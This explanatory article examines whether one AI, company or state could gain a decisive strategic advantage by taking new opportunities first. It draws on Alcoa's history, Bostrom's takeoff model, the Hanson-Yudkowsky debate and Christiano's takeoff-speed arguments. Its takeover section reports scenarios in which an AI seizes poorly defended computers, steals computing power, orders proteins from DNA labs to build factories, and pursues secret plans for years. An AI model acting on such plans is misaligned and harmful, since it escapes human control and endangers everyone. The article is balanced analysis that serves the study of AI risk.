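# Whether one AI could gain a decisive lead by taking new opportunities first

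## What a decisive lead is and what it means to take an opportunity first

New technology creates new opportunities, such as making a material cheaply for the first time or selling to a market nobody serves yet. Usually many people pursue these opportunities and each gains a little. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect this to change once AI systems are far better than people at most kinds of thinking. A single very capable AI, or the company or country that runs it, might then take so many opportunities first that nobody else could catch up with it or stop it. Other researchers expect competition to keep spreading the gains.

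### A new material and two ways it could go

Until 1886 aluminum cost about as much as silver, because nobody had a cheap way to extract it from its ore. That February Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate working in his family's woodshed, found one by running an electric current through aluminum oxide dissolved in a molten salt. Two months later Paul Héroult, working independently, received a French patent on a comparable process. Hall's company, later renamed Alcoa, cut the price from $4.86 a pound in 1888 to 78 cents in 1893, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*.

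Two patents kept American competitors out of the market until 1909, and unlawful contracts helped keep them out until 1912. After that, competitors could enter, at least in principle.

If several firms had rushed in, each would have had to undercut the others, and the price would have fallen toward the cost of production. Something like this happened to laboratory-grown diamonds. De Beers launched a brand of them called Lightbox in 2018 at $800 a carat. By May 2025 wholesale prices in the jewelry trade had dropped 90%, to not much more than cost plus a margin, and De Beers decided to shut the brand down, as IOM3 reported in *De Beers to focus on natural diamonds* (2025). The trade magazine Jewellery Monthly mentions growing supply, some of it from China, as one reason for the drop. The easy profit has gone, though prices do seem to have a floor. Some Chinese producers have since raised their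 prices for rough stones by at least 30%, according to JCK's *lab grown diamond prices show signs of stabilizing*.

By contrast, Alcoa was the only producer of new aluminum ingot in the United States from 1912 to 1940, and its output rose almost eight-fold. In the antitrust ruling *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand attributed this to Alcoa's policy of building new capacity before anyone else could enter. He could think of no more effective way to exclude rivals than "progressively to embrace each new opportunity as it opened". The court was willing to assume that Alcoa had behaved honestly after 1912. Alcoa had kept expanding before its rivals could, and each expansion left it better placed for the next.

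The company earned only moderate profits this way, averaging about ten per cent on capital over half a century. Hand thought the threat of foreign imports had probably held its prices down. So a firm can take every opportunity in its field for decades and still be far from able to dominate anything outside that field.

### The basic terms

An *opportunity* is a gain open to whoever first notices it and can act on it. To *capture* an opportunity is to take the gain so that others can no longer have it. Capture is rarely complete. Even when Alcoa had a legal monopoly in 1893, buyers shared in the gain by paying about a sixth of the 1888 price for aluminum.

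*First-mover advantage* is any benefit that comes from acting before rivals, whether or not it lasts. The management scholar Marvin Lieberman, in the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, argues that it will not last unless the market has at least one of four features: technology that the pioneer can keep to itself, scarce resources that it can buy up early, customers who would find it difficult or expensive to switch, or network effects, which make a product more attractive the more people use it. Alcoa had patents, and it signed contracts forbidding several power companies to supply electricity to other smelters. But pioneers also have expenses that followers escape. Manufacturers distrusted aluminum when it was unfamiliar, so Alcoa had to develop sample products, including a cast tea kettle, to show its uses. A later entrant would have found customers already persuaded. Lieberman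 notes that first movers often do worse than the firms that come after them.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to others through sale, publication, copying, hiring, leaks or theft. A firm is *hoarding* when it tries to prevent diffusion by keeping its discoveries for its own use. In *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2014) doubts that choosing between hoarding and sharing will be much of a strategic decision, since one will be obviously better in most situations. She gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might well have seen it as a perfect way to seize power alone but should probably have shared it anyway.

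*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A takeoff is sudden if it takes days or months and gradual if it takes years. Many writers, including Bess (2020) in *Plan B for Strong AI*, call these hard and soft takeoffs. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the improved AI that results speeds it up again. This is the usual explanation of how a takeoff could be sudden.

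### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the strongest kind of lead its name in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *decisive strategic advantage*, in Grace's summary of the definition, is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". This is a very high bar. It is higher than the ability to cause a catastrophe, since an attacker that destroys its enemies and perishes along with them has dominated nobody. A later wording of the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry suggests that the holder may even need to be safe from attacks that nobody can yet carry out. (RAND, an American research organization, has a separate term, decisive economic advantage, for an economic lead that feeds on itself until the follower cannot restore the balance.)

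Having such an advantage is different from using it. Bostrom asks whether a project will get one, and then whether it will use it to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not try to conquer the world with them. It is hard to tell whether it could have. One of Grace's readers thought that a quick series of attacks on Soviet cities might have been enough. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its industry to the German army, and doubted that a few bombs would have defeated it.

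Bostrom expects an AI to be less restrained than a human government in the same position. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), which disputes that one AI must end up in control, sets out the reasoning: the things that discourage a human organization from seizing everything would not work equally well on a machine. For example, a country offered even odds of supremacy or destruction would almost certainly decline because it is averse to risk, but an AI with different preferences might accept. This claim about motives needs its own evidence, because evidence of an AI's abilities doesn't show how it would use them.

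The advantage also depends on what rivals have at the time. According to the EA Forum entry, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that such an AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten credible retaliation. Even an AI that was astonishing by today's standards could give its owner no decisive advantage if others had something nearly as good.

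This is why the speed of takeoff matters so much in Bostrom's argument. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, reconstructs his central step as the claim that a system is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage by going through an intelligence explosion. That step is plausible only if the gap opens faster than others can close it. The paper also criticizes Bostrom for never defining intelligence in a measurable way, which makes it hard to say how large a gap would be enough.

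### Why easy profits are rare

If large gains were easy to take, someone would normally have taken them already. Economists make this idea precise for financial markets with the concept of an *efficient market*, in which traders have already taken the known chances of easy profit, so prices reflect the available information. When a share is plainly too cheap, people buy it until it no longer is. Anyone who believes they have found an obvious bargain therefore has to explain why everybody else left it alone. Markets cannot be perfectly efficient, however. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to spend money gathering it.

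A market is efficient only relative to what its participants can see and do. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy limited to those resources can make a profit. In the simplest version of one of its examples, a price moves up or down by one unit each day. The direction is random for two days. On the third day, the price rises if the two earlier moves matched and falls if they differed. The cycle then starts again with two new random moves. A trader who can remember only the previous day can't predict any of the moves, so the market is efficient for that trader. A trader who remembers two days makes a steady profit by predicting every third move correctly and breaking even on average on the rest.

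The same work also proves that traders with short memories, even when they trade as well as possible, can disturb prices in a way that lets a trader with a longer memory make more profit than it could have made without them. In the model, traders act one after another, never at the same moment, so we can infer little from the proof about how often this happens.

The efficient-market idea is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to see huge, obvious gains that the rest of the world has missed. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a far more capable newcomer, such as an advanced AI, could find gains that no one now in the market can see. Even that newcomer would face limits. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) proves that working out whether a market will reach a given state is, in general, PSPACE-complete. Such problems are thought to need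 computation that grows exponentially with the size of the input, so some of what past prices could in principle reveal may be infeasible for anyone to compute.

### Four questions

Whether anyone could go from a first success to a decisive lead comes down to four things:

1. Who notices a new opportunity first and is able to act on it?
2. How fast do others follow?
3. Does the gain from one opportunity help to win the next?
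4. Can others intervene?

The evidence from aluminum is mixed. Inventors widely thought a cheap process was worth pursuing, so Hall did not spot something that everyone else had overlooked. Large electric generators were also just coming onto the market. Together, these facts presumably explain why Héroult found the same process at nearly the same time. To capture opportunities like this one reliably, an AI would have to see them well before they became obvious to the rest of the field.

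Competitors were slow to follow, at first because of the patents and later because a newcomer faced a large organization with experienced people and established trade connections. Alcoa's growth helped it grow further, but mainly in aluminum, since skill at smelting is not much use for designing drugs. The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to skill at research, which might be useful for both. An AI good enough to improve itself would carry its gains from one field into the next in a way that Alcoa never could.

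The US government eventually intervened. During the Second World War it paid for new aluminum plants, and Congress directed it to dispose of them in a way that would foster competition, as Judge Knox recounted in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950). The industrialist Henry Kaiser's company paid $36 million for plants that had cost $90 million to build, according to Time's *aluminum kaiser buys*. By 1950 Alcoa's share had fallen to 50.9%, according to the encyclopedia article *Aluminum Company of America*. The government had decades to act and was far stronger than Alcoa. Neither advantage would be guaranteed if the leader were a very capable AI in the middle of a sudden takeoff.

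The four answers also depend on each other. Being first gives an AI little advantage, however often it happens, if rivals can copy every discovery within a week. But a small head start could grow into a large one if copying takes two years and each discovery makes the next one come sooner.

### Who the leader might be

Writers often say "the AI" takes the lead when they mean the company that owns it or the country where that company is based. The arguments differ depending on which of the three takes the lead.

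An AI system leads in its own right only if it acts on its own goals and people cannot overrule it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. The advantage could come gradually, since people might hand over control bit by bit as AI came to make up more of the economy. Sotala adds that an AI that had gained power gradually could still leap ahead later.

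A company, by contrast, has owners and staff, and its government can tax it, sue it or take it over. It also has strong reasons to sell what it makes. Grace points out that one company's AI might therefore do most of the world's work while thousands of customers directed it toward their own ends. That AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but nobody would have a decisive advantage.

For a state, a decisive lead is mostly a military matter. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *the free world must prevail*, claims that with AI far beyond human level "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes using such dominance to stop every other AI program by threats or force. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that this kind of AI could bring a decisive military advantage under certain conditions.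 It adds that if AI instead spread gradually through economies, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the leading state would not necessarily gain one.

### Three positions

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky think one AI could plausibly improve so suddenly that it would take the new opportunities before anyone else could react. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano expect AI to spread as most technologies have, with many competitors sharing the gains and no small group outpacing the rest of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in his 2019 essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a decisive lead is possible even if AI improves gradually.

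## The case that one AI could take new opportunities before anyone else

Hanson invented a company, UberTool Corp, to attack the position that Bostrom and Yudkowsky share, but the example also makes that position easy to picture. UberTool owns tools that are good for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret, using them to make its own toolmakers more productive until its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. In November 2008, Hanson put this plan to an imaginary venture capitalist and asked what it would take to convince anyone that it had even a tiny chance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the exchange ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff).

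Yudkowsky thinks an AI could do roughly what UberTool planned. The argument, put together from his writing and Bostrom's, goes like this:

1. Competition uses up only the gains that somebody can see and act on.
2. An AI far more capable than people would see gains that nobody has priced.
3. It would take them faster than anyone could copy it.
4. It would use each gain to get the next one.

### Gains that nobody has priced

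Few people would dispute that competition leaves gains untaken when no one sees them, as it did until a trader came along whose memory was a day longer than everyone else's. But it takes an argument to show that large gains of this kind remain and that an AI would find them.

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that our ignorance of what remains to be discovered should raise our estimate of what a smarter agent could gain. Nobody in the nineteenth century foresaw molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines molecule by molecule, and there are presumably things we don't foresee either. Good and bad surprises wouldn't cancel out for an AI, because it could pursue the unexpectedly good investments it discovered and leave the terrible ones alone. Uncertainty raises the value of a financial option for a similar reason, since the holder doesn't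 have to exercise it.

Yudkowsky is uneasy about this argument because it looks impossible to defeat, and he grants that such an argument is insensitive to reality. It also can't be used to estimate how large the hidden gains are or how long it would take to find them.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the great unseen opportunity is a better way of building AI, and that the human brain is the evidence that one exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm spread over about a hundred million repeating units. People used that one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how it works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. Byrnes guesses that an AI built on the same principle could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He also guesses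 that getting from the first impressive result to AI far more capable than people would take perhaps 30 person-years of research at most.

With so much money at stake, one might expect someone to have found such a breakthrough already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but he gives a few examples of things that people could have invented years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Finding an overlooked opportunity first doesn't guarantee keeping the gains, though. The makers of wheeled suitcases did not go on to dominate anything else, because anyone who saw one could copy it.

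Other ideas are hard to find, even when they look simple afterwards. Byrnes notes that many mathematical proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He also mentions causal inference, the problem of working out what causes what, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He thinks a better way of building AI could be another such idea.

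### Using each gain to get the next

Hanson compared UberTool with a real case from the 1960s, when the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if a head start in self-improving tools could ever produce a runaway lead, it would have done so here. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

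Yudkowsky's answer was what he called *recursivity*, meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work or changes how the competitor is built. A computer mouse makes an engineer a bit quicker but doesn't change the engineer's brain. People also invented and profited from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. But an AI that found a better algorithm for thinking could start using it to think.

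To show how much the speed of this loop matters, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in a Chicago rackets court on December 2, 1942. A reactor's *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. But about 0.6% of the neutrons from fission arrive late, because they come from the decay of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction needed the delayed neutrons to grow, and their delay limited how fast it could do so. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

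The reactor comparison makes the disagreement more precise, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as evidence about AI. Some gains, such as a better algorithm or the use of more servers, would help an AI improve further almost at once. Others would help only later, because somebody would have to build a chip factory first. A sudden takeoff requires the quick gains to be enough on their own, and Yudkowsky thinks they probably are. In his scenario, the AI rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, and by the time those improvements run out it is capable enough to design its own factories.

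### Why the gains might stay inside one AI

Even a very fast loop would not put one AI far ahead of the rest if its discoveries spread to the others. Yudkowsky approaches this by asking why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%.

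His explanation is that knowledge spreads across borders. China was growing quickly because it could cheaply import what richer countries had already worked out. By contrast, our ancestors moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees, which never caught up, because useful mutations in one species could not spread to the other. Compounding improvements can therefore lead to convergence or to a permanent gap, depending on whether they spread. Yudkowsky and Hanson called this the question of *locality*, meaning whether an intelligence explosion happens inside one AI or across a whole economy of them.

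Yudkowsky lists the conditions that would let one AI get far ahead of the others. There are only a few leading projects, and they publish little. Their AIs differ so much in design that an improvement to one is useless to another. The leading AI can spread onto more and more hardware while still pursuing one set of goals. Its abilities jump late in the process, for example when it learns to design molecular machinery. Under these conditions, a seven-day lead might be enough for it to shut down or restrict every competitor.

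At the opposite extreme, many projects have AIs similar enough to trade improvements freely. A project that makes a discovery earns more by selling it than by hoarding it, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping the only copy. Projects that are behind catch up using cheap knowledge, as China did. This is close to what Hanson expects. Yudkowsky adds that people might be left out even in this case, because nobody can install a new thinking algorithm in a human brain.

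Whether keeping a discovery secret is worthwhile depends largely on how soon the discovery produces results. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a case he calls too extreme to be plausible, in which a trick gives its finder superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds. The finder wouldn't sell the trick at any price, because keeping it secret for five seconds would be worth more than any buyer could offer. A rival would also be unlikely to find the same trick in that time. If the trick took five years to work, the finder would need money in the meantime and rivals would have time to find it too.

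Yudkowsky leans toward the local extreme, mostly because he expects the returns from self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else. In 2013 he also gave some weight to the variety of AI designs, but he conceded ground to Hanson on this point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this moved him "significantly" toward thinking that a world of many trading AIs was "not completely unthinkable". This part of his case has since weakened further, because nearly all the leading systems are now large language models. The rest of his argument depends on the size and speed of the returns, which is the point in dispute.

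### How long a lead has to be

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and perhaps none will ever be far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. For takeoffs of intermediate length, either outcome is possible.

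To estimate the distance, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. These are his approximate gaps between the leader and the nearest follower:

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

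He concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Gaps used to be much longer. China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years, partly because revealing it was a capital crime. Secrecy can still work for a while. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of modern encryption several years before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

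Six races between two superpowers are not much evidence, and the results are more mixed than Bostrom's summary suggests. Half of the gaps were four months or less. In many of the races, the follower had help from spies or published information, and just knowing that something works encourages others to try it. If an AI needed half a year to go from human level to far beyond it, a lead as short as those in three of the six races could easily let a rival reach human level before it finished.

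Bostrom replies that two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the *crossover*, the point where its own contribution to its improvement exceeds everything people contribute, and then three more months to become a strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start gets there in month twelve, while the follower does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first gets over the top and starts down the other side.

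He also gives a simple model of what happens after the crossover. Write *I* for the AI's ability and *c* for the constant effort that people put into improving it. The rate of improvement is the total effort divided by the difficulty of making further progress, which Bostrom calls *recalcitrance*. If recalcitrance falls in proportion as ability rises, then

- before the AI can contribute, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, which in his example means a doubling every 18 months;
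- from the crossover on, d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months. Within 17.9 months the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity, so physical limits would have to slow the growth before then. A second project following the same curve six months behind would have grown less than fourfold by the time the leader had grown a thousandfold.

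This result depends on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work itself, Bostrom's equation gives ordinary exponential growth, and the ratio between a leader and a follower six months behind stays the same. The gap widens this dramatically only if growth is superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Bostrom says that both cases are illustrations and that nobody has yet established how recalcitrance behaves around human level.

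Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes the most extreme version, in which China is six months ahead of the United States when you go to sleep and has fusion power and starships by morning. The essay is skeptical that this could happen while computing power is so often the limiting resource.

Imitation makes it harder for any leader to stay ahead, but Bostrom argues that this effect need not get stronger as the lead grows. A project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it steals them, because they only work on a more advanced system than it has.

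### What an AI has that a firm lacks

As a company grows, it gains economies of scale but loses some of them to bureaucracy and to employees whose interests differ from its own. Those employees also take what they know to competitors. Bostrom thinks an AI could avoid much of this, because its parts need not have separate preferences. It would have "no disgruntled employees ready to be poached by competitors". It could also pursue a secret plan for years.

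People find it hard to plot together partly because they might betray each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on, so everyone has a reason not to start. Bostrom points out that an AI that really is a single agent does not have this problem. A very large AI might not be a single agent if slow internal communication forced it to split into parts with their own goals. Yudkowsky considers this possibility but doubts it, noting that the parts of a human brain share one genome and do not seem to split in this way.

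An AI can also be copied, whereas a company that wants ten thousand more human experts has to find and recruit them. This may matter even if the AI is no cleverer than a person. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs of human ability could become dangerous by quickly rivaling humanity in total population and resources.

However, an AI has no property or legal standing, and it runs on computers that belong to somebody else. Yudkowsky usually answers that it could act without permission. During the 2008 debate, he suggested that one AI might take over poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. In his 2013 report, he added that an AI could email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build its first molecular factories.

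According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of Grace's post, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team could aim at something smaller, such as the world's armies, or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano replied that others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs.

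Alternatively, the AI could work through the company that runs it, which has property, lawyers and data centers. But the company's employees can resign and talk, and Bostrom accepts that leaks and conflicting interests would presumably hold a project back for as long as people operate it. So it is a mistake to credit one leader with the advantages of both arrangements, since an AI acting alone might have perfect secrecy but no assets.

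### From seeing an opportunity to taking it

The weakest step is the assumption that an AI that sees more opportunities can also exploit them. This is reasonable in software, trading or mathematics, where most of the work is computation. But world domination also requires things like factories and weapons, which take materials and time to build.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip from three hours to 72 minutes, but no vehicle could cut it to less than an hour. Likewise, minds that ran a thousand times faster than ours would not produce new technology a thousand times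 faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for experiments.

They answer that thinking can replace many of the experiments. A good enough reasoner could find the result in old data, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever guess turns out to be right. They cite general relativity, which astronomers tested at the eclipse of 1919. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful thinker did not need to wait for the eclipse. The example is favorable because astronomers had been recording the movements of the planets for centuries, while nobody has such records for a drug or a material that does not exist yet.

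Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after better methods let it map most of the genome in the last two years. An AI might do far better than those human scientists. Still, the project took thirteen years, and an effort that long would give rivals plenty of time to react.

An AI without a body could still do physical work. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* points out that people already operate factories, fly robots and perform surgery remotely, so an AI with suitable equipment could do the same. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines car factories switching to making robots, as factories switched to military goods in wartime. Until there were enough robots, unskilled workers could follow an AI's instructions over their phones. All of this is possible in principle, but somebody has to supply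 the equipment and the workers have to agree.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra expects AI companies to train their systems on this kind of knowledge, since automating chip production would be very profitable.

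A leader does not have to meet such a strict test, because it can use human workers for as long as they cooperate. Lee grants that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. However, he thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would not put up with it. An AI that depends on that many people can still be challenged.

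An AI might not depend on people forever. Economists often argue that even a far more productive partner gains from trade if each side does what it is relatively best at, a principle they call comparative advantage. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that this argument assumes the weaker partner goes on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the engine arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay. This is a reason to doubt that trade would restrain an AI that no longer needed people, but it does not remove the AI's dependence on them before then.

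Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. But Epoch observes that hardly anyone has estimated how long a specific technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, would take to develop even with such AIs. It can think of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Growth like that would give a leader an enormous advantage. But Binder's calculation assumes that the robots are already in place, and Cotra and Lee disagree by about forty years on how long it will take to reach that point.

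## The case that many competitors would take them first

Hanson meant UberTool to sound absurd, but its basic mechanism is ordinary. If tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can advance quickly together. Hanson thinks such bursts usually run out soon. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, he counted no more than three in human history that were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He could not recall any small team that had gained sudden power from such a burst. Yet the prize would be so large that even a tiny chance of success ought to tempt investors, so it is puzzling that no firm has done it.

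Hanson took Engelbart's failure as a sign that a small team cannot find enough small improvements alone. He doubts that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A firm that keeps its tools private also loses access to many of the people who might find those improvements.

Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large if competitors start with unequal resources, if one win helps with the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small if firms need inputs from each other, since a winner's gains then go partly to its suppliers. Leaks and shared standards also shrink it by making the leader easier to copy. With more competitors, the second best finishes closer to the best, but the average one finishes further behind.

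Our own form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, so a leader can eliminate all its rivals. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, and Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had become harder to contain. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but disagreed with Hanson about which ones would dominate in the case of AI.

### Expecting a winner to take everything

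Some of the apparent advantage of being first may come from people's expectations. Hanson argues in *Total Tech Wars* (2008) that a total war exists whenever a substantial group believes it does. If you think your opponents will accept nothing short of complete victory, you stop cooperating with them and put everything into winning, which gives them good reason to do the same. People can pursue a technology this way too, refusing to share it and racing to get it first, even if everyone could have profited from it peacefully.

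Hanson thinks this is usually a mistake. Most conflicts happen within a system of peace and property, where the winners rarely hurt anyone much by spending their winnings. He says that governments have wasted money on many projects to win technological races. They guess badly which races they can win, and they overestimate both the advantage of moving first and the harm of letting somebody else dominate. The essay gives no examples of these projects, so it establishes less about first-mover advantage than about how believing in it can start a fight.

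Hanson also concedes that a sudden lead is possible when a technology is missing only one piece. His example is *brain emulation*, running a copy of a human brain as software, which was the most disruptive technology he could foresee. If scanning and modeling were ready before computers were cheap enough, emulated workers would replace human ones gradually as computing costs fell. But if the last breakthrough in modeling came when computers were already very cheap, the group that made it could suddenly gain enormous wealth.

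Yudkowsky replied that expecting total war could bring it about only if progress is somewhat steep, because one participant can then pull ahead by refusing to share, while sharing prevents this. If progress is smooth enough, nobody takes everything even when nobody shares. If there are cliffs, meaning single discoveries that make a takeover possible, whoever makes the next one can take over no matter how much everyone shared before. He thought nanotechnology was probably the somewhat steep case and that AI had cliffs. Hanson answered that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs "a damn good additional argument".

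### A slightly worse version comes first

Ten years later, Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a more general reason to expect no cliffs. It goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier.
2. The slightly worse AI will be nearly as useful, both for making money and for fighting.
3. Many people will see this and pay to build it as soon as they can.
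4. When the better AI arrives, its predecessors will already have taken the easy gains, and some of those predecessors will belong to its owner's rivals.

Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody to raise half as much and train a weaker AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months. A rival could also have used the weaker AI to gain a large military advantage and then taken the company's assets.

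He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. AI that is mediocre at this will come before AI that is great at it, and people will use the mediocre kind to speed up research. In an online exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021, he sketched a future in which AI output doubles once a year for several years, then in six months, and then in three. Growth in this scenario is still explosive, but it starts from a world in which many people already have powerful AI.

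Yudkowsky's main objection is to the second step, because a slightly worse version of something can be nearly useless. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or design technology, so a small change could make them much better at both. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that spends years perfecting its products without a sales department, then sees sales jump overnight when it opens one. AI developers care about usefulness all along, so they are less likely to miss such an easy improvement.

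This reply weakens the chimpanzee comparison but doesn't rule out such an improvement. Language models are a closer example. A standard measure of how well they predict text had improved fairly steadily. The writer Gwern pointed out that nobody could have said in advance at what score the models would become useful, and that a model with a slightly worse score might be a toy. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in things people do care about, such as how much they pay for AI and how many jobs it does.

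### A test in economic growth

As a measurable test of the disagreement, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, so even the outcome that Christiano calls slow would be much faster than current growth. In the discussion after the 2021 exchange, he gave about a 30% chance that the one-year doubling would come first, and perhaps a 10–20% chance to the more abrupt change that Yudkowsky imagines.

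Christiano had chosen the threshold to describe growth faster than any in history. The research group AI Impacts looked for precedents and found two in one set of estimates, both from around the time farming began. In each case output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the numbers, which for that era come largely from guesses about population.

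Productivity figures suggest that no such boom has started in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026) that output per hour in businesses outside farming was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Total output could hardly be growing by 19% a year, because people would have to be working far more hours.

Such figures don't show which doubling will come first, because Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth. In 2021 he said that growth would probably stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. The figures would be evidence against Christiano's view if AI could do most kinds of work and growth still stayed near its present rate.

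The test itself also has a problem. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI might not show up in total output until very late. Suppose AI starts at 1% of the economy and grows tenfold every year while the rest stands still. Total output rises by 9% in the first year, 83% in the second, and more than fivefold in the third. The first one-year doubling begins when output is only about 11% above where it started. The economy would fail Christiano's test even though AI had grown at the same rate throughout.

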